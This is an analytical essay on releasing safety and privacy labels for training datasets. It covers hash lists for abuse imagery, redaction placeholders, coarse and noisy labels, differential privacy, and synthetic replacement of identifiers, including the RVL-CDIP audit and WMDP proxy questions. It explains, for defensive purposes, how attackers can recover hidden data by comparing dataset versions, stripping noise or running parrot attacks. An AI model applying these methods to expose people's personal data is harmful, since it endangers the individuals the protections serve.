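Honest users need to compare the two versions because the old one is still in circulation. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a new image dataset built partly from the English portion of LAION-5B. The team kept only the entries that were also in the stricter Re-LAION. This removed 1.29 million images, nearly all of them presumably legal, from their collection. That was a small loss for a project that ended up with 103.8 million images, and it meant the team didn't have to examine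 the removed ones.

Removing a link from a dataset also leaves the image on the website that hosts it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them taken down. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website was responsible, since LAION's curators "are not hosting any of these images". That is accurate, but anyone with the old dataset can still follow the link.

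Taking the material down at its source fixes this. It also makes differencing much less useful, because comparing the two versions then leads to dead links. Stanford had reported the links it found for removal months before Re-LAION came out, and LAION estimates that about 1,228 of the 2,236 links were already dead by December 2023. Anyone releasing a dataset who finds illegal or private material in it should report it to whoever can take it down and, where possible, wait for the takedown before publishing the cleaned version.

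### Removing images without looking at them

LAION used hashes to remove the links without opening any of them. A hash is a string of letters and numbers that a program computes from a file, and identical files always get the same hash. *All-time hash data* explains that analysts at the IWF assess each image and add its hash to a list. Anyone with the list can then hash their own files and delete the matches without looking at them.

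In early 2023, LAION had computed a hash for every image in the dataset so that users could tell if someone had replaced the picture behind a link. Because it had these hashes, LAION didn't have to fetch the images again. The hashes also covered images that had since gone offline, which PhotoDNA could no longer check.

They match only exact copies. Changing a single pixel gives an image a new hash, as IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* points out, so Re-LAION could still contain links to altered copies of known images. PhotoDNA uses a more tolerant hash that still matches after someone has resized or cropped the picture, but no list of hashes can catch an image that no analyst has seen.

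This weakens one of LAION's conclusions. LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on links to material its partners knew about, and says this refutes claims of many thousands. Thiel guessed that the true amount might be two to five times what Stanford found. The figure is an upper bound in that some of the matched links no longer work, but it is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of how much illegal material the dataset ever linked to.

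Publishing a list of hashes can be harmful even though nobody can see a picture in one, because the list is a set of safety labels with very high precision. Someone with a large collection of files could use it to find the illegal ones as easily as to delete them, and an offender could use it to check whether a service would recognize a given file. The Internet Watch Foundation also records the estimated age and sex of the children in an image and the type of abuse, so its full data would be a far more detailed index than a yes-or-no flag.

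For these reasons, organizations share the lists only under agreement. The IWF had 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, and 54 member organizations subscribed to its lists that year. Subscribers sign a license, and the IWF's *Hash List Global Deployment Audit* (2025) requires them to report how they store the list and where they use it. In the United States, 18 U.S.C. § 2258C (2021) allows NCMEC to give hashes to online services for the "sole and exclusive purpose" of stopping the sexual exploitation of children.

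Ofcom, the British regulator, proposes a similar rule for intimate images shared without consent. Its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) would have services protect their sets of hashes from unauthorized access, interference and exploitation.

LAION proposes mixing the real hashes with vast numbers of irrelevant ones and publishing the combined list. This would help small research groups that have no agreement with a child-protection organization. However, an added hash helps hide the real ones in a collection only if it matches a file there. The added hashes would therefore have to come from harmless images that are common online, and everyone who used the list would delete those images too. A licensed list avoids this loss, and child-protection organizations have so far preferred it.

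Hashing cannot replace decoys when an old version survives. If the publisher of the ten-record corpus announced the removal of record 7 by giving only its hash, a reader with version 1 could hash all ten records and see which one matched.

### What a placeholder reveals

A redacted span can reveal something even if nobody has an older version, because the redaction is visible. FineWeb2, for example, replaces email addresses with placeholders. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* reports that 3.74% of documents contain one, a rate that would amount to about 990,000 of the 26.5 million documents in the Slovak corpus.

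So few real email addresses are left that the placeholders mark nearly every page that once had one. If every placeholder replaced a real address, the placeholders identify these pages with a recall of over 99% and a lift of about 27, which is higher than the lift of any classifier in the earlier table of published results.

Each document in the corpus comes with the URL of its source page. If the page is still online and unchanged, a reader who sees a placeholder can open the page and read the email address there. If the page is gone, the original Common Crawl copy may still contain the email address.

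This adds very little risk for email addresses. They have a standard format, so anyone who wants a large number of them can search the raw web pages directly. Redaction also achieves its main purpose even when the source is still available, because a model can't learn an address from text that no longer contains it.

Placeholders are riskier for rare and sensitive details. A mark that reads "patient number" or "home address" shows the category and exact position of what was removed. A releaser can reduce the risk by using the same mark for every type of personal data. Suppose a corpus contained 990,000 redacted email addresses and 100 redacted patient numbers. With separate marks, a reader could search for the 100 patient numbers directly. With a single mark, one redaction in about 9,900 would be a patient number, so the redacted email addresses would make the patient numbers harder to find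 without further changes to the corpus. The surrounding words might still show that some redactions are patient numbers.

Other ways of hiding the connection to the source have larger drawbacks. A publisher could delete the span and close the gap, but a sentence like "call Ana on after six" still shows that something is missing and makes worse training text. Leaving out the web addresses would make it harder for site owners to find their pages and ask for removal. It also wouldn't stop someone from finding the page by searching for a distinctive sentence.

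A placeholder is therefore a poor way to protect someone whose home address is still on a public page and who would be in danger if the wrong person found it. It would be safer to remove the whole record, along with enough other pages from the same site that its absence doesn't stand out, and to ask the site to take the address down.

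## Publishing coarser or noisier labels

Withholding a label also takes it away from honest users. A publisher can often release a weaker version instead, which still supports filtering or auditing but is a poorer index to the harmful content. The *Microdata* chapter of Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues' *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (2025) divides the methods that statistical offices use on individual records into two groups. Some methods reduce detail, which leaves the values true but vague, while others distort the data, producing values that look exact but are sometimes false.

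### Coarser labels

| Level | What a flag leads to | What honest users can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Span | A few words | Delete the words and keep the rest of the document |
| Document | One document | Filter the corpus; draw samples to audit |
| File of many documents | Thousands of documents, nearly all harmless | Spot faulty files |
| Web domain | All of one site's pages | Drop sites that are mostly harmful; see where the harm comes from |
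| Corpus total | No particular document | Compare corpora; check whether a filter worked |

Fine labels also serve most uses of coarser ones, because anyone can aggregate them. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), for example, combined public quality labels for every page in a Common Crawl crawl into a figure for each host (roughly, each website). Nobody can recover the page labels from the host figures, so coarse labels offer some protection, but only if the publisher keeps the fine ones private.

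Flagging a whole document instead of marking the harmful span helps least when the harmful text has a fixed format. Someone who knows only that a newsletter contains a phone number can find the number with a short script. A document-level flag better protects a sentence that reveals someone's illness, but honest users can no longer use the label to remove only that sentence.

Large corpora usually come as many files. Suppose the invented corpus of 100 million documents comes in 10,000 files of 10,000 documents each, in random order. The publisher marks every file that contains a document flagged by the better label, the one with the 0.01% false-positive rate. That label has about 10,900 flags, which fall in about two-thirds of the files. The lift drops from 8,300 to about 1.5, so a searcher gains almost nothing. The marks are also useless for filtering, because dropping the marked files would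 remove two-thirds of the corpus. An auditor would learn more from the number of flags per file. A typical file has one, so a file with 300 suggests that a bad source got past an earlier check. A searcher would notice that file too, so the publisher should deal with it before releasing the counts.

Domain flags make good filters when a whole site is bad, because flagging one spam site can remove thousands of pages. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) describes web corpora of South Slavic languages whose makers inspected the most frequent domains by hand. They removed 1% of the text crawled in 2021 and 2022 but about 15% of the text crawled in 2024, probably because automatically generated text had become more common. Abuse is harder to remove this way because people often post it one comment at a time on otherwise ordinary sites.

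A publisher can also keep a label on every document but make its values coarser. Top coding merges all values above a threshold. If the publisher replaces every score above 0.5 on the first invented label with "above 0.5", a searcher can no longer start with the highest-scoring documents, one in three of which were harmful. Global recoding merges categories. If 60 pages of dangerous chemistry and 29,940 abusive posts share a single "unsafe" flag, only one in 500 flagged documents is about chemistry, but a keyword search would separate the two groups in seconds. Merging works better when the categories share a vocabulary.

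According to *Microdata*, offices recode the whole dataset, including the parts that were already safe, to keep the categories uniform. Publishers of safety labels have another reason to do this, because a vague value used only for the worst documents would show which documents those are.

### Extremist speech in Dolma

Nikolaev and Mattheis published findings at several of these levels in their August 2026 study of Dolma. They randomly sampled 200,000 documents from about five billion, excluding code. Gemma 4 flagged 195 documents under the UK government's definition of extremism, and 205 and 301 under two definitions by researchers. GPT-4o mini confirmed 157 of the 205 and 176 of the 301. When the team gave each of four models all three definitions at once, the number of confirmed documents ranged from 217 to 280.

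Mattheis read 30 texts closely and judged ten to be extremist and six to be hate speech, about half in total. Nine of the extremist texts were right-wing, including two that called for violence, and one was left-wing. If the same share holds for all the confirmed documents, the sample contains roughly 100 extremist or hateful ones, or one in 2,000. At that rate, Dolma would contain 2.5 million. Even allowing for a tenfold overcount, the paper estimates hundreds of thousands.

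Readers can use these totals to see how large the problem is, but not to find any of the documents. A total means little without its definition, since in these figures one model's count of flagged documents rose by half when the definition changed.

Nikolaev and Mattheis then checked whether domains could help screen a corpus. The 16 extremist and hateful documents came from 16 different domains. Most of the plainly extremist sites had no other documents in the sample, and the sites with more than one were largely message boards and information sites. The researchers concluded that domain statistics have limited value for screening. However, they separately checked a forum known for organized harassment, which had five documents in the sample and seemed worth filtering out.

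The sample is too small to settle the question. It includes about one Dolma document in 25,000, so a site with a single document in it could have a handful in the full corpus or tens of thousands. A count over all of Dolma might well reveal sites worth dropping. But the study does show that much of this material is scattered, and a domain filter would miss that part.

The paper's appendix names the domains, with a short description and a document count for each. This probably adds little risk, because the list is short and people looking for such sites can easily find them. But the argument depends on the counts, so an entry such as "extremist blog, one document" would have supported it equally well. The list also includes a satire site and an investigative archive of leaked chats, and anyone who copied the addresses into a blocklist would block those too.

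Leaving out the names alone would have achieved little, because another appendix reprints the texts Mattheis read, and a reader can trace a text by searching for one of its sentences. Reprinting them lets other experts check some very difficult judgments. The team could have kept most of that benefit by sending the texts to researchers on request.

### Randomized response and post-randomization

The oldest method of adding deliberate noise comes from surveys on sensitive subjects. In randomized response, which Warner proposed in 1965, each person uses a private chance device, such as a die, to decide whether to answer truthfully. If p is the probability of a true answer and π is the real share of people for whom the answer is yes, the share who say yes is:

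λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π), which gives π = (λ + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have had depression, and each person answers truthfully with 75% probability. About 75 of the 100 say yes, and so do about 225 of the other 900. From these 300 yes answers, the researcher estimates the share who have had depression as (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) ÷ 0.5 = 10%, which is correct. But only a quarter of those who said yes have had depression, so any of them can plausibly deny having had it.

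*Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2021) applies the technique to training labels. A label with K possible values keeps its true value with probability e^ε ÷ (e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise takes one of the other values at random. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more noise and stronger protection. The survey above has K = 2 and an ε of about 1.1.

Gouweleeuw, Kooiman and colleagues (1998), in *Post Randomisation for Statistical Disclosure Control*, moved the chance step to after the data are collected. A statistical office that already holds the true values changes some of them at random, following a table P that gives the probability of each true value becoming each published value. *DP2-Pub* (2022) notes that this is mathematically equivalent to randomized response. Users who have the table can estimate the true counts T from the published counts X:

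T = (P⁻¹)ᵗ X

In other words, they multiply the published counts by the transposed inverse of the table.

Gouweleeuw and colleagues use an example to show why noise hides rare cases so well. A population has 100 surgeons, one of them a woman, and a statistics office changes each person's recorded sex with a probability of 10%. On average, about ten of the 99 men are then recorded as women, so a surgeon recorded as a woman has only an 8% probability of being the actual woman. If the office changed each record with a probability of 1 in 10,000, that figure would be 99%.

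### Differential privacy for published counts

Differential privacy is a guarantee about how much one record can affect what a publisher releases. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, a method M must satisfy:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

For a count, a publisher can meet this condition by adding random noise from the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centered on zero:

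published count = true count + Laplace(1/ε)

One record can change a count by at most one, which is why, as NIST's *Counting Queries* explains, noise of scale 1/ε is enough.

This noise protects against the subtraction described earlier, which revealed that a forum had three posts with dangerous knowledge. With ε = 0.5, the forum's total and its two published category counts each have a typical error (standard deviation) of about 2.8. Subtracting the category counts from the total gives three plus or minus about five, so a reader can hardly tell whether the forum has any such posts. The published counts, all above 100, remain accurate to within a few percent.

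The protection weakens with every release, because the ε values add up. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains the total ε as a limit on how well someone can test whether a particular record is in the data. At ε = 1, a test with a 5% false alarm rate can detect a record that is there at most about 13% of the time. At ε = 3, the guarantee offers almost no protection. A publisher who updated the forum's total every month with fresh noise at ε = 0.5 would reach ε = 3 in six months.

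The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If it covers single posts, an author with 40 flagged posts gets a much weaker guarantee, with an ε up to 40 times as large. Similarly, the noise in Facebook's dataset of shared web addresses protects single actions rather than everything a user did. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) adds that researchers who ignore the noise can get biased results.

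Facebook's dataset also leaves out addresses shared publicly fewer than about 100 times a month. A similar cutoff on flagged pages per domain would protect small sites but leave a list of the worst ones. Adding noise wouldn't hide those, because a site with 40,000 abusive posts would still have a published count close to 40,000. Differential privacy suits counts that might expose a person, but it does little to hide a whole site that is hazardous.

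### Flagging a random 1%

Noise can also protect the flags on individual documents. With the better invented label, one flagged document in 12 is harmful. Suppose the publisher also flags a random 1% of the unflagged documents without showing which flags are random. This adds about a million flags, which include roughly one of the 100 harmful documents the label missed.

| Random share flagged | Harmful share of flagged documents | Reading time per harmful document | Corpus lost by discarding all flagged documents |
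|---|---|---|---|
| None | One in 12 | 12 minutes | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | One in 123 | 2 hours | 0.1% |
| 1% | One in 1,120 | 19 hours | 1% |
| 10% | One in 11,000 | 23 eight-hour days | 10% |

At 1%, the searcher has to read about 93 times as much, while a developer who discards everything flagged loses about 1% of the corpus. That loss is also fairly benign because the extra documents are chosen at random, whereas a classifier's own mistakes tend to remove particular subjects, such as medical advice.

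The noise hinders the searcher much more than the developer because harmful content is rare. The developer's loss depends on the number of random flags relative to the whole corpus, while the searcher's depends on their number relative to the real flags, and here there are 92 random flags for every real one. If a perfect label flagged the 2.1% of C4 pages that are toxic, adding a random 1% of the rest would lower its precision only to 68%, which would barely hinder a searcher.

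Noise should add flags but never remove them. Ordinary randomized response with a 75% chance of a true label would leave a quarter of the harmful documents unflagged and flag a quarter of the harmless ones, which would ruin the filter.

*One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis, Kotsoginannis and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this kind of protection, which covers only the sensitive records, and proves that the odds that a record is sensitive can rise by at most a factor of e^ε. Flagging a random 1% corresponds to an ε of about 4.6, which limits the rise to a factor of about 100. That is a weak guarantee for a person with a secret, but a large improvement on a lift of 8,300.

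Their proof assumes that the searcher knows of no connections between records, but web pages from the same site are often connected. On a forum with 1,000 pages in the corpus, the noise would flag about ten, so a forum of that size with 300 flagged pages would stand out. A publisher who wants to hide such sites has to add noise to whole sites as well, which means losing much more text.

### How a searcher can remove the noise

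The 19-hour estimate assumes that the searcher reads every flagged document. If the searcher first runs a public classifier on those documents alone, the noise adds little more than the computing cost, which is $20 to $84 at the earlier prices, a hundredth of the cost of labeling the whole corpus. Even the worse invented label, with its lift of 90, would leave a set in which about one document in 13 is harmful if its mistakes were unrelated to the better label's, or one in 26 if it repeated all of the better label's mistakes.

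Random flags are easy to remove because most of them look wrong. Gouweleeuw and colleagues warn that if a man is recorded as having been pregnant, the record has obviously been changed. A bread recipe flagged as hate speech is just as obvious. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) describes a method that draws random labels from a model's predicted probabilities for each item. A publisher could likewise flag extra documents that resemble the harmful ones. These would be much harder to identify, but developers who discarded them would lose news reports and health advice instead of a random 1% of documents.

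Adding fresh noise to each version lets a searcher filter it out by comparing versions. If the publisher drew a new random 1% for a second release, a searcher could keep only the documents flagged both times, and one in 23 of those would be harmful. A third release would bring the figure back to one in 12. *RAPPOR* (2014) describes a system for collecting private statistics from users, which avoids a similar problem by drawing a noisy answer once and reusing it. A publisher should likewise keep the same random flags in every version.

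The noise makes the flags unusable for some honest purposes. Only about 1% of the flags in the noisy release come from the original label, so training a classifier on them would mostly teach it that ordinary text is harmful. Correcting for a known noise rate can help in principle, but a searcher could use the same correction to build a better detector.

The noise also makes it impractical to count rare harms. A researcher can still estimate how many documents the original label flagged, as (1,010,791 − 1,000,000) ÷ 0.99 = 10,900. This estimate is typically off by about 1,000, which is tolerable for the total, but an error that size would make the estimate useless for a category with 60 flagged pages.

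Noise is hardest to remove from labels that add knowledge, such as the chemist's notes in Lantern, because no public classifier can identify the false notes. But safety researchers couldn't rely on notes that were often wrong, and someone with bad intentions might still find them better than guessing. Withholding such labels from the public release is simpler and safer.

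## Replacing real content with synthetic content

Synthetic replacement changes the labeled content itself, whereas a noisy label still sometimes leads to real content. If an invented phone number replaces a member's real number in a club newsletter, a label on that span no longer leads to the member, and the newsletter still reads normally.

Statisticians proposed two versions of this idea for survey data in 1993. Donald Rubin suggested that statistical offices publish only synthetic records. An office would fit a model to its survey data, use the model to generate records for people who had not taken part, and release several sets of these records so that researchers could see how much their results varied between sets. Statisticians call this fully synthetic data. Roderick Little suggested keeping the real records and replacing only the values that were sensitive or could identify someone,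 which gives partially synthetic data.

Fully synthetic records contain only the patterns that the generating model captured, so researchers can't use them to find others. Partially synthetic records are more faithful to the original data, but each one still describes a real person, and the values left unchanged may identify that person.

Fully synthetic data can also leak information about real records. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (2025) describes an attacker who sees only a model's synthetic records. These cluster where the real records were dense, so the attacker can approximate real records from the cluster centers. The attack worked on several kinds of generator, including language models. Records from dense regions are usually typical and single out few people, but the result undermines any promise that synthetic records have no link to real ones.

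In a training corpus, putting invented values into real documents is a form of partial synthesis, and writing whole documents about invented people is full synthesis.

### The audit of RVL-CDIP

Developers use RVL-CDIP, a standard benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages, to train and test models that sort documents into 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and resumes. The pages come from an archive of about seven million documents that US tobacco companies had to disclose in lawsuits. The archive includes personnel files and tax forms that their authors never expected to become public.

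In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) report that a team of nine read the pages for sensitive personal data and found it on 15,956 of them, or 4.0% of the corpus. Two people read about half of the pages, and one expert read the rest alone. The team didn't hire crowd workers, partly because that would have shown the data to many more people.

The team had first tried four automatic detectors, which it tested on 1,773 pages whose contents it already knew.

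| Type of data | Number in RVL-CDIP | Best recall among the four detectors |
|---|---|---|
| US Social Security number | 2,342 | 97% |
| Date of birth | 12,800 | 82% |
| Place of birth | 6,125 | No detector covers it |
| Marital or parental status | 4,228 | No detector covers it |
| Home address | 3,908 | No detector separates it from a business address |
| Home telephone number | 1,801 | No detector separates it from a business number |
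| Health status | 60 | No detector covers it |

The annotators left names unmarked because names appear on most letters and are usually harmless. They marked Social Security numbers and dates of birth instead, because a name becomes dangerous when it appears with either one.

Larson and Leach then released a version of the corpus in which invented values replace most of the marked ones. Their software compares the words around a marked spot with 19 fonts and picks the closest match, then measures the size, thickness and slant of the print. It fills the spot with paper texture copied from nearby, redraws any printed line that crossed it, and writes the new value. Finally, it adds the flecks and faded strokes of an old scan, because clean print would stand out.

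Each new value has the same format as the old one. A date with slashes becomes another date with slashes, a ZIP code matches the state printed beside it, and a number that appears twice on a page gets the same replacement both times. The software cannot generate health descriptions, signatures and a few other types, so it leaves those regions blank. They make up 3.8% of the 39,435 marked regions.

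Realistic invented values can belong to real people. The software draws Social Security numbers from about 889 million valid combinations, and the United States has issued roughly half a billion, so about half of the invented numbers probably belong, or once belonged, to someone. Such a match does little harm when the number appears beside another person's name. An invented phone number is a bigger problem because a stranger may get the calls. Telephone authorities reserve some numbers for use in fiction, but a reader who knows the reserved range can tell which numbers are invented.

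To check whether replacement damages the data, the team ran a classifier on 445 resumes in four versions: the original, one with black boxes over the sensitive spots, one with white boxes, and one with invented values. The classifier predicted the same category for all four versions of every resume. Its confidence changed by an average of 0.0036 with black boxes, 0.0022 with white boxes, and 0.0024 with invented values.

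Protecting people therefore has almost no effect on the classifier's performance in this test, but white boxes worked as well as invented values. The argument for invented values depends on other uses of the pages. If a box covers a date, nobody can use the page to test whether a model can extract that date, and a model that takes the text as input loses the words under the box. The test is also easy, because the marked spots cover less than 2% of most affected pages and the classifier processes each page as an image.

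### Does withholding the locations help?

Larson and Leach publish only totals for the sensitive data they found, not its locations, types or values. They reason that because the original corpus can still be downloaded, a list of locations would lead readers straight to each Social Security number. They also deleted annotators' notes that said a page contained personal data. A separate file lists the codes that lawyers had stamped on the pages, and they removed eight entries from it that looked like Social Security numbers.

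However, the cleaned pages have the same file identifiers as the originals, so anyone who has both versions can find the real values by comparing them. Neither the paper's release policy nor its Broader Impact Statement mentions this comparison. Saving the pages in a new format slightly changed every page, but the change is much too faint to hide a new line of text. An appendix mentions the change, but only discusses whether it makes new accuracy figures less comparable with old ones.

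How much this matters depends on what people could find without the withheld list. Presidio, the detector with 97% recall on Social Security numbers, is a free tool from Microsoft, so someone looking for those numbers hardly needs the list. The paper doesn't report precision, so the number of false alarms is unknown, but a reader can dismiss most of them at a glance. However, the detectors worked from text from a commercial text-recognition service, and free software might read old typescript less well.

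Even the corpus's ordinary category labels make Social Security numbers easier to find. In an earlier sample by the same group, 7.7% of resumes contained one, compared with at most 0.6% of pages overall, so a page labeled "resume" was about 13 times as likely to contain one as a page picked at random.

Comparing the versions would reveal much more about the types of data that none of the detectors covers. These seven types, which include home addresses and family details, account for over half of the sensitive values. Withholding the locations is therefore least useful for Social Security numbers, the authors' example, and would be most useful for these seven types if the versions couldn't be compared.

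Decoys would help only a little. The software could also replace harmless dates on another 160,000 pages, so that about one changed page in 11 would contain sensitive data. But a reader comparing the changes would still recognize a Social Security number immediately, as with the phone number in the ten-record corpus.

A better remedy is for the sites that host the original corpus to replace it with the cleaned version. The authors recommend that researchers use the cleaned version by default. They also cleaned four smaller datasets from the same archive, because the same page can appear in several datasets. But the archive itself is still public, and RVL-CDIP contains less than 6% of its documents.

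Releasing the cleaned corpus still seems right, because every group that switches to it stops copying thousands of real Social Security numbers. The paper concludes, "with less confidence than we would like", that this benefit outweighs the risk of describing what was removed. Withholding the locations also has a drawback, since the nearly 40,000 hand-marked regions would have been excellent training data for better detectors.

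### Hiding in plain sight

Automatic tools always miss some identifiers. If a hospital's tool replaces every name it finds with a placeholder, any name still visible must be real. If it uses invented names instead, a missed name looks like all the others. Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2013) tested this approach on clinical records in *Hiding in plain sight*. They concluded that, if their results held more widely, tools with a recall of 94% to 98% could in effect protect more than 99% of identifiers, because readers wouldn't recognize most of the missed ones as real.

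A tool with 94% recall misses 60 identifiers in every 1,000, so reaching 99% requires that readers recognize fewer than 10 of those 60. Later evidence from *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* was less favorable. It reports that this method keeps human readers from recognizing about 70% of the missed identifiers, so they would still find about 18 of the 60.

In 2019 the method's developers tested it against a stronger attack, which they called a parrot attack because the attacker imitates the defender. The defender ran a tagger trained to find personal information over 800 notes from outpatient visits in Washington State, replaced everything it tagged with invented values, and shared the result. In half of the notes, the attacker marked everything that looked like personal information, whether real or invented, and trained a second tagger on those marks. The attacker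 then ran this tagger on the other half and looked for identifiers it missed. If the second tagger misses an oddly written name, the original tagger probably missed it too, so the name is probably real.

The attacker correctly picked out 211 of 310 real identifiers (68%) but also mistook 191 invented ones for real, so about half of the guesses were right. The table applies these rates to tools with different recall, assuming the rates stay the same.

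| How someone looks for missed identifiers | Exposed per 1,000 at 94% recall | Exposed per 1,000 at 98% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a release with placeholders | 60 | 20 |
| Reads a release with invented values | 18 | 6 |
| Uses a parrot attack on invented values | 41 | 14 |

Invented values still protect about a third of the missed identifiers from the parrot attack, but raising the tool's recall from 94% to 98% helps more.

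Stanford's medical school, which uses the method, argued in *A new paradigm for accelerating clinical data science at Stanford Medicine* (2020) that the attack didn't apply to its records. It said an attacker would have to break into its secure data center, mark all the real and invented identifiers, get the data used to train its tagger, and build a matching tagger. The data center is a real barrier, but a public corpus that anyone can download would have to rely on the invented names instead. An attacker also doesn't seem to need the original training data, because the attacker in the 2019 test trained the second tagger on the shared notes.

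### When invented names stop hiding real ones

The method needs many more invented identifiers than real ones. In *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's commercial replacement tool. The tool replaced 78% of the marked identifiers in English medical queries but only 52% in Spanish case reports. A reader who picked an identifier at random from the Spanish reports would have almost an even chance of picking one the tool had left unchanged.

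The invented values also have to look realistic. Bao and colleagues ran 11 detectors, which found 75.9% of the original values and 74.7% of the invented ones that replaced them. Values from Faker, a free program that makes up names and numbers, were often easier to detect than the originals. One language model found 82% of the Faker values and 78% of the originals in the same places. Real identifiers are messier, with initials, misspellings and odd formats, so a reader may be able to pick out any that remain among very tidy invented ones.

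Using the same invented name for a person throughout a corpus lets researchers follow a patient from one note to the next. But if the tool replacing the names misses a single mention of the real one, a reader can learn who the invented name stands for everywhere it appears. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* therefore proposes varying the invented name between mentions, though this makes the text less realistic.

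In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) tried several attacks on consistent invented names in medical letters, court judgments, news and email. They replaced anything that at least one of 13 detectors flagged. This left one of 2,800 mentions of people visible in the medical letters, but the detectors also flagged 13% of the words that weren't identifiers. The detectors did worse elsewhere, leaving a name in 47 of 1,268 judgments and in 790 of 5,994 documents from news and other genres.

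One attack matched the most frequent invented names to the most common real ones, but this matching recovered nobody. The only names it got right were ones the detectors had missed. Another attack compared the words around each name in the email collection, since people tend to write about the same things. Among 3,697 people, it ranked the right person first 72% of the time in the original emails, and 0.9% after replacement, or 3.9% with training. Both rates after replacement are still well above chance, so replacing names doesn't fully hide people's identities.

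In a third test, a language model had to choose the right name from ten candidates for a person in a court judgment. It was right 99.5% of the time on the original text, 34% when a placeholder replaced the name, and 11% when an invented name did. Guessing would give 10%. Maier and colleagues suggest that the model has partly memorized the published judgments and that a wrong name misleads it. An attacker can easily remove the advantage of invented names by replacing each one with a placeholder.

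Publishing labels with the text can undo the protection that synthetic replacements provide. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) notes that labels for personal information can raise the risk of identifying someone, even when they mark only invented values. If a release marks every invented name, a reader knows that any unmarked name is a real one the tool missed. This exposes the real names with less work and fewer errors than the parrot attack.

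*SHIELD* (2026) releases real clinical notes with invented identifiers and adjusts the position labels to fit the new text, so that others can test detectors on them. Its other protections are careful. It shifts all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, which preserves the time between visits. But the safety of a release like this depends almost entirely on the annotators having missed no identifiers. Larson and Leach avoid this problem by withholding the positions, which is a better reason for their policy than the one they give. Their policy also fails, though, if someone compares the pages with the originals.

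### Dangerous knowledge and harmless proxies

An invented phone number is safe to release because it no longer leads to the real person. Instructions are different because they are dangerous if they work. If a language model replaces working weapons instructions with a new version that also works, releasing the new version is still hazardous. If the new version is wrong, it is safer but teaches false science, and the releaser needs an expert to confirm that it is wrong.

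Maini and colleagues rewrote unsafe web pages to explain the dangers without giving the methods. This approach avoids this problem when the method isn't needed, but testing whether a model knows dangerous things requires content close to the method. Testers usually use a proxy, which is harmless material that people with the dangerous knowledge would also tend to know.

The best-known example is *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which O'Brien and colleagues used to test their filtered models. It contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, though *ICCU* (2026) lists 3,668 in the version it uses. The questions cover prerequisites for the dangerous knowledge, topics close to it, or separate pieces of it. A similar test on forging banknotes might include questions on how printers mix inks, how people copy concert tickets, and how mills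 make watermarked paper.

Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Experts also removed any question they considered sensitive. Two more experts reviewed every biology and chemistry question for sensitivity, and lawyers checked the set against US export rules. The questions cost over $200,000, or about $48 each. Anyone can download them, but researchers must apply for the expert-selected biology papers. This restriction makes sense because each paper may be harmless alone, but the selection is an expert label that shows which ones matter.

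Li and colleagues say that a public benchmark can't list every area of biology with dangerous uses, so they chose areas that they thought would add little risk. This leaves gaps in the benchmark that its users can't see.

The experts had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and the team used them as a private test of the proxy. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team applied a method for removing dangerous knowledge. This is good evidence that scores on the public questions reflect scores on the sensitive ones. But with only 122 questions, a score near 65% has a margin of error of about eight points. The private set is also a small, concentrated hazard that someone has to keep secure.

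Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model may know many separate facts without being able to combine them into a plan. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a model can guide a beginner through a long project or use dangerous information in the prompt.

Proxies are safe to publish because they don't contain the harmful content, but this also makes them a poor test of a filter. A classifier that catches every text on ink and watermarks might still miss real forgery instructions written in slang. A releaser can use proxies to develop and share a filter, but someone with access to real examples has to check it privately.

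Removing proxy knowledge can also remove useful knowledge. The team's removal method lowered one model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance, but its score on a broad test of general knowledge only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, the model's scores on ordinary virology and computer security fell sharply. Students and defenders need those subjects too, and a developer who looked only at the two overall scores would miss the loss.

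### Detectors trained on invented people

Personal data is much easier to invent safely, and developers now do it on a large scale. *Meddies-PII* (2026) describes a million invented clinical documents in 17 languages, with software that repairs or rejects any document that doesn't meet its specification. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) uses two other collections, one of 55,940 fictitious financial records and one of 9,674 detailed profiles of invented people. Developers can publish the exact position of every name and number in such documents because the labels don't lead to real patients or customers.

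Synthetic content still leaves some room for misuse. The invented identifiers in *REDACT* (2026) pass the same arithmetic checks as real ones, because a detector might otherwise learn to spot them by their errors. A catalog of valid-looking identifiers could also help someone make false credentials, so the release terms forbid forgery, impersonation and attempts to identify people. These terms can't stop a determined forger, who could find the arithmetic rules elsewhere.

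Detectors trained on invented documents find real identifiers. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) describes a detector trained entirely on text generated by language models. The detector had the best overall score of those compared on two collections of naturally written text, one legal and one medical. Its main fault was flagging too many names, including those of some products and organizations. When the tool replaces what it flags with invented values, these mistakes damage the text but don't expose anyone.

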